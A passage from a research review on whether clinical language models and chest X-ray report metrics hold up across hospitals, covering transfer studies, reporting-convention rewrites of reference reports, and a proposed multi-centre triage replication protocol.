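or about 9%, and GPT-4 would have missed roughly two in five of them. The estimate is rough because it depends on four notes. It does mean that a difference of 0.9 points between two hospitals can't be taken as a difference in how their doctors write.

### Detectors of biased language at a second hospital

Researchers at Mount Sinai also trained a smaller model to recognise biased language, but it did much worse on notes from Boston. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) began with 55 words that can praise or stigmatise a patient, such as "pleasant" and "noncompliant". They took 1,015 short passages containing these words from Mount Sinai notes on births and 275 from discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV, the Boston dataset. Clinicians labelled each passage as stigmatising, privileging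 (favourable to the patient) or neutral.

The team measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. Its best model, a version of GatorTron, scored 0.96 on new passages from Mount Sinai and 0.66 on the MIMIC passages. This is a drop of 31%, although the paper's text has 44%.

Landi and colleagues attribute the fall in performance mainly to differences in medical specialty. In birth notes, "difficult" often describes a delivery ("a difficult extraction"), while in one MIMIC note it describes a man with a history of alcohol abuse who was "a difficult historian", meaning he gave a poor account of his illness. Many of the model's errors came from psychiatric notes, which are unlike anything in its training data. The explanation is plausible, but all the birth notes came from New York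 and all the other notes from Boston, so the data can't separate the effect of specialty from that of hospital. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and describe an earlier study by Harrigian and colleagues in which performance fell at a second hospital system even though the specialties overlapped.

Part of GatorTron's fall must have come from the MIMIC passages being harder to label, rather than from moving a trained model to a new hospital. Llama 3.3, which the team tested without training it on either hospital's passages, also scored lower on MIMIC, with 0.60 compared to 0.78 on the New York passages. Its score fell by 0.18 and GatorTron's by 0.30, which suggests that harder passages account for more than half of GatorTron's fall, though the two models differ too much for an exact split.

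The MIMIC passages may have been harder partly because of how the team picked them. It drew the Mount Sinai passages at random, so common words dominated. From MIMIC, it took exactly five passages for each of the 55 words, including 13 words that never appeared in the birth notes. A random sample from MIMIC would probably have been easier.

In the opposite direction, GatorTron trained on MIMIC passages scored 0.80 on other MIMIC passages and 0.71 at Mount Sinai. Landi and colleagues conclude that training on a mixture of specialties helps a model transfer. However, few MIMIC passages were left for testing, so the confidence interval around the 0.80 runs from 0.65 to 0.91. The true drop could be near zero or twice the measured 0.09.

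*Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* describes a detector that did not lose accuracy at a second health system. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to find stigmatizing language in MIMIC-III notes from intensive care. It was right 97.2% of the time on MIMIC notes it had not seen and 97.9% of the time at the University of Wisconsin's health system. The researchers had labelled more than 77,000 notes, while GatorTron trained on about 600 passages. Their task was also simpler, with two labels instead of three. The two studies' scores can't be compared directly, because a model can reach high accuracy by calling everything neutral if most notes are neutral, whereas the F1 score in the Mount Sinai study gave each of the three labels equal weight. Still, the Wisconsin result shows that detectors trained on MIMIC don't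 always fail at other hospitals.

### US-trained models on Pakistani notes

*Assessing equitable use of large language models for clinical decision support* (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence that a drop in performance can come from a mismatch between training and test notes. The study used 200 notes from Shaukat Khanum Memorial Cancer Hospital in Lahore, Pakistan. The researchers trained four medical language models to mark every medical problem, test and treatment in a note. They trained one version of each model on public US notes and another on the Pakistani notes, then tested each version on both.

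| Model | Trained US, tested US | Trained US, tested Pakistan | Trained Pakistan, tested Pakistan | Trained Pakistan, tested US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| BioMegatron | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

Each model did best on the kind of notes it was trained on. Models trained on Pakistani notes did nearly as well on those notes as the US-trained models did on US notes. Both groups did much worse on notes from the other country. If the team had tested only the US-trained models, their low F1 scores in Pakistan might have meant that the Pakistani notes were harder.

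The pretraining data for GatorTron and ClinicalBERT included MIMIC-III notes from Boston. BioBERT was pretrained only on published research, yet its performance fell no more than ClinicalBERT's in Pakistan. Pretraining on the Boston notes therefore doesn't seem to have affected the size of the drop much.

ChatGPT, which was not trained on either set, instead scored higher on the Pakistani notes (0.91) than on the US ones (0.77). Its recall and accuracy are identical in every test, unlike those of the other models, so the researchers probably averaged its results differently, and its scores are best compared only with each other. A general model may be less prone to this kind of loss because it has not been fitted to one set of notes. However, results from one old model, GPT-3.5, on 200 notes are weak evidence about current systems.

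The peer-reviewed version of the study, *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (2026), reports losses for the medical models of 15% or more on this task and 35% or more on answering questions about a note. Training on local notes recovered much of the loss. Hasheminasab and colleagues call the losses a sign of bias, but in this report's terms they are evidence of an unrepresentative sample, because the study didn't compare groups of patients within the Pakistani hospital.

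### Hospitals within one health system

A model's performance can vary even among hospitals that share an owner, a city and a record system. In *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied ClinicLLM, a model trained on 7.2 million notes from four New York hospitals in one health system. It uses the note a doctor writes early in a hospital stay to predict whether the patient will be readmitted within 30 days of going home.

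ClinicLLM did worse at hospitals that had contributed fewer notes, and for patients who were older, had several serious illnesses, or had government or unspecified insurance. Further training on each hospital's own notes raised performance by 0.25% to 11.74%, with the largest gains where notes were scarce. All four hospitals had supplied training notes, so these results are not external validation, and the model could well do worse at a hospital outside the system than at any of these four.

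The main measure was the AUC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk score to a patient who returns than to one who doesn't. If most people in a group are at high risk, ranking them is hard, and a doctor might struggle just as much. A low AUC for older patients therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model misjudges them as a group.

Note length also helped explain where ClinicLLM did badly. The model can process only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, and the notes for this task averaged about 1,200 words, so it could process less than half of a typical note. It would miss a patient's earlier illnesses at a hospital where doctors list them at the end of the note, but not at one where doctors list them first. Newer models can process far longer texts, which removes this problem.

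Researchers had concerns about race and insurance in models built on hospital records before the current generation of language models. Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, examined a benchmark model that used MIMIC-III measurements to predict deaths in hospital. They tested it on patients from Boston and Stanford, then retrained it on the Stanford patients. They reported fairness problems for Black patients and those with public insurance.

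Other language models have transferred more successfully. SBDH-Reader, which uses a language model to extract social details such as housing and drug use from notes, was built on MIMIC and also worked on records from a Texas hospital. Lang1, a family of models trained on NYU Langone's notes and web text, also transferred to an outside health system. Tools that extract stated facts have an advantage because a phrase like "lives in a shelter" means the same in Boston and Dallas, whereas the chance of readmission depends on how each hospital decides who can go home.

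### Why scores fall, and how to tell the causes apart

The simplest reason for a model to score lower at another hospital is a different mix of patients. Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients with one illness and 60% of patients with several. At a hospital where 80% of patients have one illness, it scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%. At a hospital where only 40% do, it scores 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60 = 72%. The score is 12 points lower even though the model's accuracy within each group is the same at both hospitals. Researchers can check for this by reporting results for each group separately, or by weighting the second hospital's patients to match the first hospital's mix. If the weighted score is 84%, the mix explains the difference.

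The correct answer for a patient can depend on local medical practice. A nurse in Bordeaux and a nurse in Boston could agree about a patient's condition and still assign different triage levels, because their scales use different criteria. Readmission can also be recorded inconsistently. If a hospital's records don't show admissions elsewhere, a patient readmitted to another hospital is counted as not readmitted, and this will happen more often in a city with many hospitals. Better predictions can't fix these differences, so researchers need an outcome that both hospitals record in the same way, such as death within 30 days.

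The people who label the notes may also follow different rules. In "severe chest pain", one team might mark all three words as the medical problem and another only the last two. Either choice is reasonable, but a model trained on one team's labels will score lower against the other's. This could explain part of the drop in Pakistan, where six local clinicians labelled the notes and other people had labelled the US ones. It is less likely to explain the drop between Mount Sinai and MIMIC, because the same three clinicians labelled both sets. When two teams do the labelling, each can also label a sample of the other's notes, and their disagreements limit the score any model could reach.

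After researchers account for differences in patients, practice and labels, the remaining differences between hospitals are mostly in how the notes are written, including their language, abbreviations and layout. Training and testing at both hospitals, as in the Pakistani study, shows whether one set of notes is harder or the two are just different. Running a general model on both sets without further training also tests this and takes less work. To separate the effect of specialty from that of hospital, the Mount Sinai team would need birth notes from a second hospital or notes from other departments at its own. The team proposes adding other specialties.

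Researchers often remove some of these differences before the test begins. Landi and colleagues replaced the names in the New York notes with three underscores to match MIMIC, a small change that privacy rules partly forced on them. Researchers testing a MIMIC-trained system on 293 patients from a Chinese hospital made a larger change by putting the records in the format of MIMIC-CDM, the abdominal pain benchmark. A good score on that test is evidence that the system can diagnose Chinese patients whose records look like Boston's, but much weaker evidence that it can work from the records as the hospital's own doctors wrote them. Reformatting or translating a note can expand abbreviations, settle ambiguities and put the findings in the order used in the model's training data.

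Converting records is still useful if researchers test the model on both the original and converted versions. Suppose a model scores 85% in Boston, 80% on converted records from a second hospital and 65% on that hospital's original records. The 15-point gap between the two versions comes from language and layout, since the patients and their diagnoses are identical. Differences in patients, practice and labels could account for at most the remaining five points, unless the conversion made the cases easier.

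## Experiments on scoring and local reporting conventions

A model's score can also fall at a second hospital because of the human-written text that researchers compare its output with. Two radiologists may describe the same X-ray findings quite differently, and a model may score better against the report worded more like its own. Most experiments on this problem use chest X-ray reports. Researchers can rewrite the radiologist's report, which serves as the reference, and leave the model's report unchanged.

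### How metrics score a report

Radiologists can't read every report a model generates in a large test, so researchers use a metric, a program that scores each generated report by comparing it with a reference report. For example, a reference might read "Moderate left pleural effusion", meaning fluid between the left lung and the chest wall. One model writes "Moderate right pleural effusion", a dangerous mistake because a doctor could drain the wrong side. Another correctly writes "Moderate fluid around the left lung".

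| Metric | "Moderate right pleural effusion" (wrong) | "Moderate fluid around the left lung" (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the reference | 3 of 4 | 2 of 6 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| GREEN | 0 | 1 |
| CRIMSON | 0.5 | 1 |

The oldest metrics measure word overlap. BLEU-2, which comes from machine translation, counts the single words and word pairs that two texts share, so it gives a higher score to the wrong report here.

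RadGraph-F1 compares clinical terms and the relations between them. According to *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*, a program turns each report into a graph, and the final score is the average of the F1 scores for matching terms and matching relations. The wrong report matches three of the four terms and two of the three relations, so it gets (0.75 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.71. The correct report matches only "moderate" and "left" and none of the relations, so it gets (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25. The program that extracts the terms also makes mistakes, and *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* reports an F1 score of 0.73 to 0.82 for that program.

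According to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, the RadCliQ score combines BLEU, RadGraph-F1, BERTScore (a general measure of text similarity) and a comparison by CheXbert, a program that recognises 14 common chest findings. The score is meant to match the number of errors a radiologist would count, so lower is better. Its second version, RadCliQ-v1, is the default for ranking models on *ReXrank* (2024), a public leaderboard for models that write chest X-ray reports.

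The newest metrics use a language model as the judge. For GREEN, Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a small model on 100,000 pairs of reports that GPT-4 had annotated. It lists the findings that match the reference and six types of error: false findings, missing findings, wrong locations, wrong severities, and comparisons with earlier X-rays that the report adds or leaves out. It also decides which errors are clinically significant. The score is:

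GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

If no findings match, the score is 0. Normal findings also count as matches, so correctly reporting a normal heart size can earn credit.

*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) ignores normal findings and gives each abnormality a weight of 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it is not urgent but would change treatment, 0.25 if it matters little, and 0 if it is harmless or expected at the patient's age. Calcium in the aorta has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but may have a higher weight in a 25-year-old. A report that calls an abnormal X-ray normal scores 0, and one with more false findings than correct ones scores below 0. In the example, the effusion has a weight of 0.5 and naming the wrong side incurs a penalty of 0.5, so the report gets 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or half, of the credit for the finding. The reasoning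 is that the report still draws a radiologist's attention to a real effusion.

Much of the evidence that these metrics agree with radiologists comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC. Both teams used ReXVal, in which six radiologists counted the errors in 200 candidate reports for 50 MIMIC X-rays. A metric that does well on ReXVal could still do badly when the reference reports follow different reporting conventions.

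### Reports from six hospitals

In *ReXamine-Global*, Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024) tested seven metrics on 240 chest X-ray reports, 40 from each of six hospitals in Australia, Germany, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and the United States. The reports from Taiwan used many abbreviations, such as "Rt" for "right". The American reports were longer than average and often had several subsections. The German reports contained odd words such as "delineable" because software had translated them into English.

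GPT-4 first rewrote each report in the style of an example from MIMIC. It then introduced errors into a few lines of the rewritten version, and the result served as the model-generated report. Each metric scored this report against the radiologist's original and against the rewritten version. Those two references were supposed to contain the same findings (a clinical expert checked ten of the rewrites), so a metric that responded only to medical content would give about the same score both times.

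Six of the seven metrics gave significantly better scores against the rewritten version at every hospital. For the American reports, the average BLEU-2 score rose from 0.24 to 0.74 and RadGraph-F1 from 0.44 to 0.71. The exception was FineRadScore-GPT-4, which uses GPT-4 to count the lines that need correcting. Its count was lower against the rewritten version at all six hospitals, but only by about a quarter of a line on average, and none of the differences was significant.

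The experiment probably overstates the effect of style. The team told GPT-4 to keep the other lines "exactly the same" when it introduced the errors, so the faulty report shared whole sentences with the rewritten version. Two radiologists with the same habits would rarely write identical sentences. The experiment shows that six popular metrics depend heavily on wording, but its results are a poor guide to how many points a real model would lose at a hospital with a different reporting style.

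Two doctors, an internal medicine specialist and a radiology resident, also counted the errors in the faulty reports. The team measured how closely each metric's ranking of a hospital's reports matched the doctors' ranking, using a correlation where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. With the original references, FineRadScore-GPT-4's correlation ranged from 0.34 in Germany to 0.60 in Saudi Arabia. Every other metric had a negative correlation for at least one hospital, and BLEU-2's was negative for all six. With the rewritten references, FineRadScore-GPT-4's correlation rose at five hospitals, reaching 0.78 in Australia, but fell to 0.52 in Saudi Arabia.

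With only 40 reports per hospital, these correlations are imprecise. A measured correlation of 0.2 could easily come from a true correlation of 0 or 0.4. Nearly all the reports also contained a few errors each, so there was little difference in quality for a metric to detect.

A report's score can fail to reflect how many errors it contains. One report from Australia had six errors but a BLEU-2 score of 0.42, well above that hospital's average of 0.23, because mistakes such as "left" for "right" change few words. Another had only one error but scored 0.09. The radiologist had written a single sentence about probable bronchitis, while the report being scored also included a statement that there were no other findings.

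One of the team's examples is less convincing. RadGraph-F1 gave 0.35 to a report in which the doctor had counted one error, and the team considers this too low. But the error was reporting signs of pneumonia that the radiologist had ruled out, so a low score seems reasonable. The doctors' count is the weaker measure because it gives serious and trivial errors the same weight.

### The same findings under other conventions

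Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, avoided the problem of shared sentences by testing reports that real models had written from X-rays. They changed only the references. With a radiologist's guidance, they first sorted reporting conventions into four groups:

| Group | Convention | One habit | Another habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Structure | A heading for each part of the chest | Continuous prose |
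| | Section | Comparison with an earlier X-ray in the findings | Comparison in the impression |
| Completeness | Scope | Every normal and abnormal finding | Mainly the key abnormalities |
| Granularity | Anatomical detail | Nodule in the "right upper lobe anterior segment" | Nodule in the right lung |
| | Measurements | An effusion 4 cm high | A moderate effusion |
| Language | Terms | "Cardiomegaly" | "Enlarged cardiac silhouette" |
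| | Uncertainty | "Worrisome for" | "Concerning for" |
| | Negation | "No pneumothorax" | "Pleural spaces are clear" |

OpenAI's o3 model rewrote each reference to change one of these conventions. A second instance of o3 checked that each rewrite made the intended change without altering the diagnosis or the implied treatment. If it rejected a version, the first instance tried again, up to five times. The team left out rewrites that would have needed new information, such as a measurement the radiologist never gave. Four of the conventions could change in either direction, so there were 12 kinds of rewrite.

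Thirteen radiologists compared 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports, ten for each kind of rewrite in each of four datasets. They rated 89.4% of the pairs equivalent and found a minor discrepancy, too small to affect treatment, in another 9.4%. The team counted both groups, 98.8% of the pairs, as preserving the clinical meaning. The other six pairs differed enough that they might have changed a doctor's decision. In a separate task, the radiologists rated the rewritten report at least as realistic as the original in 92.7% of pairs.

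Errors this rare can't account for large shifts in a model's average score. If a rewrite changed the meaning of 1.2% of the references, and a metric's score fell from 1 to 0 for each of them, the average would fall by only 0.012. But the radiologists all gave the same rating for only 68.5% of pairs, so whether two reports mean the same thing is partly a matter of judgment.

The team then scored nine open models on 13,533 X-ray studies: 10,000 from ReXGradient, 2,882 from MIMIC-CXR, 590 from IU X-ray and 61 from CheXpert Plus. Nine models and four datasets give 36 average scores for each metric. For each kind of rewrite, the researchers calculated how much each of the 36 scores changed, as a multiple of the standard deviation of the original 36. They then took the range covered by the middle half of these changes:

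| Metric | Average over the 12 rewrites | Most disruptive rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.083 | 0.345 |
| GREEN | 0.245 | 0.739 |
| RaTEScore | 0.384 | 1.443 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | 0.512 | 1.101 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.741 | 1.542 |

RaTEScore compares clinical terms by similarity of meaning. The figures measure how unevenly a convention affects models and datasets. If a rewrite lowered every score by the same amount, the range would be 0, however large the drop. By this measure, RadGraph-F1 was about nine times as sensitive as CRIMSON.

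Part of the sensitivity comes from how the team ran the test. The models wrote only the findings section, and the metrics scored only that section, so when a rewrite moved a comparison from the findings to the impression, it disappeared from the reference. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that this can inflate the effect of section changes, but they kept the setup because most evaluations work this way.

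In one case from IU X-ray, a rewrite lowered the GREEN score of an unchanged report from 0.833 to 0. The radiologist had reported a stable granuloma, a small lump of inflamed tissue, in the left lung, along with several normal findings. The report by the model CheXagent missed the granuloma but correctly described normal findings. A score of 0.833 is what the formula gives for five matches and one significant error:

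5 / (5 + 1) = 0.833

The rewritten reference, which radiologists had judged equivalent to the original, kept the granuloma and condensed the normal findings into a more general statement. GREEN's language model no longer matched CheXagent's detailed normal findings to that statement. This left no matches, so the score was 0.

This is an extreme case, and GREEN's average scores changed much less. A change this large is most likely with nearly normal X-rays, where most of the possible matches are normal findings. CRIMSON doesn't count normal findings, so CheXagent's report should get the same score against either reference.

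### Rankings that change with the reference

Reporting conventions can also change which model ranks first. Scored with RadCliQ-v1 against the original MIMIC references, Libra ranked first of the nine models and CheXOne third. When the references left out most normal findings, CheXOne ranked first and Libra second. Of the 12 kinds of rewrite, CheXOne was significantly ahead of Libra in six, Libra was significantly ahead in two, and they tied in the other four.

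A model scores better when the reference reports happen to follow the same conventions as its own. MedVersa tends to describe the heart and the space around it together, using the word "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its ReXGradient reports, compared with 0.7% for MedGemma-4B. Merging the references' separate statements about the two structures into one improved MedVersa's RadCliQ-v1 score by 0.07 and worsened MedGemma-4B's by 0.13.

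Rewriting did not change the outcome of most comparisons between models. Comparing nine models in pairs on four datasets gives 144 comparisons. With RadCliQ-v1, a typical rewrite reversed the order of the two models and changed the statistical conclusion in 7.0% of them, or about ten. This happened in 7.6% of comparisons with RadGraph-F1 and 4.7% with RaTEScore, and was rare with CRIMSON. Reporting conventions are therefore unlikely to make a poor model look excellent, but they can decide the order of models with similar scores, as at the top of a leaderboard. Changing two or three conventions together generally disrupted the rankings more, which matters because a radiologist who leaves out normal findings may well use less anatomical detail too.

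Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved*, report a public competition with 24 models, which they ran through *ReXrank*. They found that models specialising in one dataset generally did best on that dataset's own test cases. Two versions of a model called MoERad, one for IU X-ray and one for MIMIC-CXR, show the pattern:

| Metric and version | Tested on IU X-ray | Tested on MIMIC-CXR |
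|---|---|---|
| RadGraph-F1, IU version | 0.341 | 0.122 |
| RadGraph-F1, MIMIC version | 0.178 | 0.143 |
| GREEN, IU version | 0.665 | 0.174 |
| GREEN, MIMIC version | 0.584 | 0.240 |

On IU X-ray, the IU version's RadGraph-F1 score was almost double the MIMIC version's, but its GREEN score was only 14% higher. Much of its advantage there probably came from learning the local wording. But on MIMIC-CXR, the MIMIC version's lead was larger with GREEN (38%) than with RadGraph-F1 (17%), so wording is unlikely to explain all the advantage of training on local reports.

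The competition also ranked the models separately at 30 hospitals and clinics. MedVersa came first at several and between 17th and 20th at three others. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that models do not generalise well across institutions. They may be right, but each site's own radiologists wrote its references, so differences in reporting conventions could explain some of the variation. Chance could also explain some of it, since the 10,000 studies came from 67 sites, an average of about 150 each.

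Developers have begun to use this argument about their own results. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) shows that MedGemma-4B ranked first on ReXGradient under a RadGraph-based score, with 50.5%, while the developer's own model ranked first under a language-model judge, with 73.0%. The developer says that RadGraph's matching breaks down when the references are heavily structured. That fits the rewriting experiment, where structured references strongly shifted RadCliQ-v1 scores, but the developer has an interest in preferring the metric that ranks its model first.

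### Triage levels, billing codes and diagnoses

Local habits can affect any reference that people produce during their work. Triage studies, for example, usually score a model against the urgency level a nurse assigned. Triage scales differ between Bordeaux and Boston, and nurses using the same scale may disagree about borderline patients, such as someone with mild chest pain and normal vital signs. The German triage study measured agreement of up to 0.75 between models and nurses. That could be close to the best possible result or well short of it, depending on how often two nurses would agree about the same patient.

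Experts can differ even on a well-defined task. The six ReXVal radiologists counted errors in the same reports using the same six categories, yet any two of them differed by an average of 0.83 clinically significant errors per report. This average ranged from about 0.5 for the closest pair to about 1.4 for the furthest apart. Ostmeier and colleagues found that GREEN's error counts differed from those of individual radiologists by an average of 1.02, not much more than the radiologists differed from each other. If only one radiologist had counted the errors, GREEN's measured accuracy would have depended on which one it was.

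Billing codes reflect the patient's condition less directly, because hospitals record them mainly to get paid. In an invented example, two hospitals each treat 55 patients for pneumonia. At each hospital, X-rays confirm the disease in 40 patients, and the other 15 get antibiotics as a precaution. A model identifies exactly the 40 confirmed cases. One hospital codes all 55 patients as having pneumonia, so the model appears to find 73% of cases. The other uses the code only after a positive X-ray, so the same model appears to find 100%.

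Discharge diagnoses also depend on judgment. The MIMIC-CDM benchmark includes only patients whose discharge summary lists one of its four diseases first. If a patient has both pancreatitis and a serious infection, one doctor may list the pancreatitis first and another may list the infection first. A benchmark built by the same rules at a second hospital could therefore include a different kind of patient.

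Researchers can measure how much these habits matter by having nurses from both hospitals judge the same cases. If the two groups assign different levels to 15 of 100 cases, a model that always agrees with one group will disagree with the other on those 15.

### Scores for different groups of patients

Reporting conventions could make a fair model look biased if doctors write up some groups of patients differently. Suppose that privately insured patients mostly have their X-rays at a clinic whose radiologists list every normal finding, while patients with public insurance go to one whose radiologists write short reports. A model makes one significant error in every report for both groups. GREEN finds five matches per report at the first clinic and one at the second:

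- private insurance: 5 / (5 + 1) = 0.83
- public insurance: 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50

An audit of unequal accuracy would report a large gap, although the model makes the same number of errors for everyone.

The same mechanism can hide a real difference. If the model has six matches and two errors per report at the first clinic, and three matches and one error per report at the second, both groups score 0.75, even though the privately insured patients get twice as many errors.

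X-ray reports plausibly differ between groups of patients. GPT-4 detected biased language more often in New York emergency notes about Black and homeless patients, though these notes are not X-ray reports. Neither Banerjee and colleagues nor Jeong and colleagues compared scores between groups of patients, so their experiments show that wording can change scores but not that it distorts measurements of bias.

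Researchers could use the rewriting method to test directly whether score gaps between racial groups come from reporting conventions. MIMIC's emergency records include race and can be linked to the same patients' X-rays. Researchers could score a model for each group against the original references, then rewrite all the references to follow one convention and score it again. If a gap of 0.08 between two groups shrank to 0.01, most of it would have come from the way radiologists wrote the reports. Researchers would also need to compare normal and abnormal X-rays separately. In the *ReXrank* competition, 89% of MedVersa's reports on normal X-rays had no significant error, compared with 43% on abnormal ones, so any group with more disease would get lower scores.

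Rewriting the references won't correct them if radiologists overlook more rib fractures in one group of patients than in another. Other radiologists would have to read the images again without seeing the original report.

### Local conventions as part of a good report

Following local conventions can be part of writing a good report, so their effect on a score is not always a flaw. Putting a tube into a large vein near the lung can puncture the lung, so a doctor who has just placed one wants the report to state that there is no pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around the lung). If the report mentions only abnormalities, the doctor has to assume that someone checked for a pneumothorax. At a hospital where radiologists always state that there is none, leaving this out could cause confusion or lead to a phone call.

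Jeong and colleagues accept this point. They write that when a hospital is considering a model, the references should follow that hospital's conventions, because keeping to them "may itself be an integral part of report quality". They add that a brief reference can't be used to check a detailed report. If the radiologist wrote "right lung nodule", nobody can tell from the reference whether a model was right to place the nodule in the upper lobe.

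This argument also exposes a weakness of CRIMSON. Baharoon and colleagues left normal findings out of the metric because radiologists differ so much in how they report them, and this omission is probably why the metric is so stable. But it also means that a report gets no credit for explicitly ruling out a pneumothorax, even when that was the reason for the X-ray.

Accuracy and fit with local conventions are both worth measuring, but they should be scored separately, because a hospital that sees only a combined score can't tell whether a low score reflects errors or poor fit. Poor fit is much easier to fix. GPT-4 could rewrite reports from six countries in the style of one Boston example, but rewriting can't add a pneumothorax that the model missed.

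### Better references and better metrics

For general comparisons between models, Jeong and colleagues recommend scoring each report against several equivalent references and publishing how much the scores and rankings vary. This would show that the order of Libra and CheXOne depends on the convention, which readers can't see from a single ranking. The team has released 120 of its validated MIMIC pairs through PhysioNet, so developers can check whether a new metric gives similar scores against both references in a pair. But all 120 come from one hospital, and rewriting can't reproduce every difference between hospitals. Merging anatomical details was possible for only about 29% of the ReXGradient reports, and adding measurements was hardly ever possible.

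Banerjee and colleagues suggest rewriting both the reference and the generated report in a common style before scoring. In their experiment, this improved FineRadScore-GPT-4's agreement with doctors at five of six hospitals. Rewriting takes little effort, but the rewriting model can introduce errors, and the team's expert checked only ten of the 240 rewritten reports.

Another approach is to choose metrics that respond less to style, but some stable metrics don't respond to medical errors either. In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) tested eight metrics on reports that seven models had written from chest CT scans. When a language model rephrased the reports, GREEN and CRG changed least, while RadGraph-F1 changed by between −42% and +69%, depending on which model had written the reports. But CRG, which only checks whether a report mentions certain abnormalities, correlated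 negatively with experts' ratings. When the team put several errors into a correct report, BERTScore fell by only 0.02, while GREEN fell by 0.61.

GREEN's scores also correlated best with the experts' judgments (0.70), followed by RadGraph-F1's (0.53). These correlations may not apply to ordinary reports, because Sharma and colleagues calculated them on 175 reports chosen because the metrics' scores differed most. Nobody independently checked that the rephrased reports kept their meaning, so some of the changes in score may reflect altered content.

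CRIMSON and GREEN agree about equally well with radiologists, so CRIMSON's main advantage is its stability. On the ReXVal reports, the rank correlation with the radiologists' count of significant errors was 0.61 to 0.71 for CRIMSON and 0.62 to 0.70 for GREEN, depending on how the candidate reports were chosen. On RadJudge, a set of 30 test cases, CRIMSON passed all 30 and GREEN passed 10. But the same team designed both CRIMSON and RadJudge, and several of the cases test principles built into CRIMSON, such as ignoring normal findings.

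The number of errors GREEN found correlated better with the radiologists' error counts than the GREEN score did, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.80. Some improvement is expected, because both are counts of errors. But an error count also doesn't depend on how many normal findings the reference lists, so it is less likely to drop sharply as CheXagent's score did. Researchers who use GREEN could publish both numbers without extra work.

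Baharoon and colleagues built CRIMSON, a language-model judge, on GPT-5.2 and averaged five runs because its output varied. The rewriting experiment used a smaller version based on MedGemma, which hospitals can run on their own machines without sending reports to another company. The stability figures apply to that version, and Jeong and colleagues warn that a different judge could produce different results.

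A hospital choosing a model should score it against its own radiologists' reports, ideally ones that followed a written policy on what to include. It should also have radiologists count the errors in a sample of the generated reports, since no metric has proved reliable everywhere. Even FineRadScore-GPT-4, the best of the seven metrics in *ReXamine-Global*, had a correlation of only 0.34 with the doctors' error counts when it used the original German reports.

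## What a multi-centre replication would require

Most comparisons between hospitals have covered only two, which often differed in patients, notes and triage scales all at once. A replication planned across about ten hospitals could measure how much a result varies and narrow down the reasons. A good candidate is the finding in *Disparity Laundering* that models gave slightly more urgent triage to emergency patients described as Black than to otherwise identical patients described as White. The effect has a clear direction and is simple to measure, and all 120 cases came from one source, MIMIC.

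Researchers would first have to decide what counts as a successful replication. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) separates several questions, including whether an effect exists in at least one study, whether the average effect differs from zero, and whether all the effects go in the same direction. For example, the average gap could favour Black patients even if the gap ran the other way at a quarter of hospitals. The replication should report both the average gap and how much it varies between hospitals, because a hospital outside the study needs to know what to expect for its own patients.

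### A protocol for one triage finding

Before any hospital ran a case, the team would publish a protocol fixing the model's version, settings and instructions, the rule for choosing patients, and the analysis. The main measure could be the net gap, the share of cases where the Black version gets the more urgent level minus the share where the White version does. If those shares are 6% and 4%, the net gap is 2 percentage points.

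The team should identify the model by more than its product name. REFINE, a reporting checklist, calls for the exact version or interface identifier, such as "GPT-5-2025-08-07", the release date, and the date the training data end. The team should also send every hospital the same 100 invented cases. If one hospital's answers differ from the others' by more than the instability floor, its software or settings probably differ too.

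The hospitals should differ in patients, language and record system. Ten American teaching hospitals would be easier to recruit, but their results would be weak evidence for how a model performs at a rural hospital or one in another country. The type of hospital also matters. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. The tumour was malignant in 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres and 10% at the others, and every prediction model separated malignant from benign tumours better at the cancer centres.

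Ten hospitals are too few to separate the effects of patients, language and record system by statistics alone, but pairing hospitals that differ mainly in one of these would help. An English-language and a French-language hospital in Montreal share a city and a public health system, so a difference between them would be stronger evidence of a language effect than a difference between Boston and Bordeaux. Two hospitals with similar patients but different record software would make another useful pair. A single pair can differ for some unrelated reason, so the team would need two or three pairs of each kind to be confident.

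Each hospital would draw 1,000 adult emergency visits at random from the past year, without matching them to the patients in MIMIC. Local staff would prepare each case twice, once with the complaint, vital signs and other triage data in the template from the Boston study, and once as the nurse's own note in the original language. A gap that appears with the template but not with the notes would suggest that the effect depends on how researchers write the cases.

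Because the researchers add the race word themselves, they can test its effect even at a hospital with few or no Black patients. But the word may have different associations in a French or Chinese note. The researchers could use the same labels everywhere for the main comparison, and separately test groups that matter locally, such as Han and minority patients in China.

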